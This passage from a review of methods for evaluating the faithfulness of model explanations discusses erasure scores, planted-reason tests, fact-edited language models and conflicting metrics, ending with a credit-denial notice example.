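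Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, and their rules are simpler than much of what a classifier learns from real text. A method that finds one decisive token might still fail when the evidence is spread over a paragraph. The study tested attribution methods but did not calculate erasure scores for them. Testing the scores would require checking whether they rank the methods by how well they identify a planted reason.

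### Optimising the score directly

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, provide results of both kinds. They mainly ask why, if erasure scores measure the quality of an explanation, people use LIME or gradients instead of searching for the explanation with the best score.

They did this with a beam search for the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which they applied to a RoBERTa classifier of short film reviews. Edin and colleagues later used a very similar search to find the limits of AOPC.

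They also planted known reasons in a separate experiment. They gave the reviews random labels, so that the original words predicted nothing, and then inserted a sentence that matched the label, such as "I like this movie." or "A total waste of time." One version added a sentence to reviews of both classes, and the other only to positive reviews. The last two columns show how many of the inserted words each method ranked at the top.

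| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Words found, both classes | Words found, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Gradient, size | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
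| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The erasure scores correctly put every real method above random scores, as Chan and colleagues' results would suggest. They are much less reliable at ranking the real methods. The gradient has by far the worst erasure scores of these methods, but it found more of the planted words than SHAP or integrated gradients in both versions. Leave-one-out has the second-lowest comprehensiveness of the real methods, but it tied with LIME for finding the most planted words when both classes had inserted sentences.

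The gradient's low erasure scores may arise because its size cannot show that a word counts against the prediction. This matters less in the planted-sentence test, where the planted sentence always supports the label. The two sets of results also come from different trained models, which may explain part of the disagreement between them.

The beam search did best when only one class had inserted sentences. If that class is positive, removing the sentence from a positive review leaves an ordinary review, like those used for the negative class in training. The search came fourth when both classes had inserted sentences. Removing one then leaves a kind of text that never appeared in training. Zhou and Shah say the search did worse here because erasing words does not turn the text into one from the other class, which fits the more general concern about unfamiliar inputs.

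The search's top erasure scores are circular, because the search selects its rankings by those scores. Zhou and Shah prove a similar result for leave-one-out. One measure in their study correlates each word's score with the effect of deleting that word alone. Leave-one-out defines the score as that effect, so its correlation is always 1. Zhou and Shah add that anyone can turn an explanation method into a measure on which it ranks first, by scoring explanations on how far they are from its output.

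Whoever produces an explanation can compute its erasure score, because the score uses only the text, the explanation and the model's outputs. Predictions do not have this problem, because testers compare them with labels that the model cannot see. Testers can create a similar hidden answer for explanations by planting a reason for the model to rely on and checking whether the explanation identifies it.

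Zhou and Shah also looked for signs that the search had exploited their two target scores. The search was usually competitive on four other measures. It needed to erase 25.2% of the words to flip a prediction, compared with 28.1% for LIME, the next best method. When they added random noise to the rankings, the search's advantage shrank but did not disappear. These checks are only partly independent because all of the measures delete words from the same kind of text. A ranking that exploits the model's reaction to fragments could do well on several of them. Random scores did best on one of the four measures, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in that measure.

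The obvious way to find the words that change the output most when deleted is to search for them. This is also practical, since a version of the search that keeps only one partial ranking took 0.38 seconds per text, compared with 4.75 for LIME, and still scored better. For someone who wants to know what the model relied on in the original text, the planted results are the relevant ones, and the search was only sometimes the best method there. Zhou and Shah recommend the search to practitioners, but they also want researchers to judge explanations by whether they measurably help people, for example in finding errors in a model.

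### Two models with one answer and different reasons

Planted tokens cannot test an explanation written in sentences. To test such explanations, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited facts in language models so that the reason for an answer would be known. For example, for the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they edit one copy of a model to have Berlin as the capital and another to have London. Both copies should answer "No", but only the first should do so because it has Berlin as the capital.

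They then test a measure on the first copy with two explanations, one mentioning Berlin and the other London. The measure succeeds if it gives the Berlin explanation a strictly higher score. The answer is the same in both cases, so any difference in score has to come from the reason given.

The study covered simple facts, analogies between cities and countries, counting objects of a certain type, and questions that need several steps of reasoning. In the counting task, one copy classifies a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, so it still counts two fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". Zaman and Srivastava mostly made the edits by putting the new facts in the prompt, and wrote the explanations to match the edits.

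They tested seven measures with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. Four are the previous section's tests, which shorten or alter written reasoning. A fifth, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. None of the seven is a token-erasure score like comprehensiveness. The table shows the diagnosticity of CC-SHAP and the four reasoning tests when the explanation comes before the answer. Guessing would score 0.50.

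| Measure | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Added mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
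| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

Many of these scores are close to chance (0.50). Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure, but it was significantly better than chance in only five of eight cases, counting the analogies. Replacing the explanation with filler worked well for facts with Qwen and badly with Gemma. No measure was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions, although there were only 200 of them, so a score had to reach about 0.57 to be significant.

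The two remaining measures scored between 0.000 and 0.077, largely because their yes-or-no results produce many ties. On the facts task with Qwen, the filler test scored 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed and 0.824 when it used the change in the model's scores. The graded versions of all four tests on written reasoning did better than the yes-or-no versions on every task. Four measures tried on Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters showed no clear trend with model size.

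The method depends on the edits working. As a check, Zaman and Srivastava measured how often the edited model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. It did so almost every time for facts but less than half the time for analogies, perhaps because the edits contradicted very familiar knowledge. Because of this low rate, the table leaves out the analogies. Even for facts, a higher probability for the matching explanation doesn't quite show that the model used that reason to answer.

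These results show that commonly used measures can fail to distinguish a true reason from a false one when both lead to the same answer. We can't infer from them how comprehensiveness would do in a similar test.

### Three scores with three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues doubt that there is one right faithfulness score for better tests to identify. They prove that such scores can conflict by giving a case where comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity each rank a different explanation first.

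A model gives a score of 20 to a text with four features, A, B, C and D. Erasing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. If the tester keeps only two features, the model's score is 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D. The table compares three attributions, using each attribution's top two features as the rationale. The infidelity test erases one feature at a time.

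| Scores for A, B, C, D | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | **0** | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | **20 − 7 = 13** | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | **20 − 1 = 19** |

The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of erasing each feature. Of the three rationales, keeping B and C preserves the most of the model's score, and erasing C and D lowers it the most. These statements are all true, and the calculation has no random error, so more careful measurement would not remove the disagreement.

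Similar reversals occur with trained models. Chan and colleagues compared four attribution methods on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked best and leave-one-out worst on the fraction of tokens erased before the prediction flips. The two swapped places on sufficiency.

The word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims, so even a very reliable measure can test the wrong claim for a particular use. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want people to justify their choice of measure by the explanation's form, the rules it must follow and its purpose. It makes sense to do this before seeing the results, because a developer who chose afterwards could pick whichever measure favoured a preferred explanation.

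Their main case is the notice that US lenders send to rejected applicants. They examine a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It takes the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile, and divides it among the factors using the same game-theory rule as SHAP. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The rule divides the joint effect equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. An applicant whose credit-use figure was wrong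 would not learn from the notice that the figure had affected the score.

That is a drawback, because one purpose of the notices is to help people find errors and improve their applications. But ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can miss relevant factors. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing one makes no difference, so neither would appear in the notice. On the separate question of whom to compare the applicant with, Shanklin and colleagues find clearer support for choosing someone who only just qualified instead of someone with an excellent record, because the notice is supposed to explain why this applicant fell short of approval.
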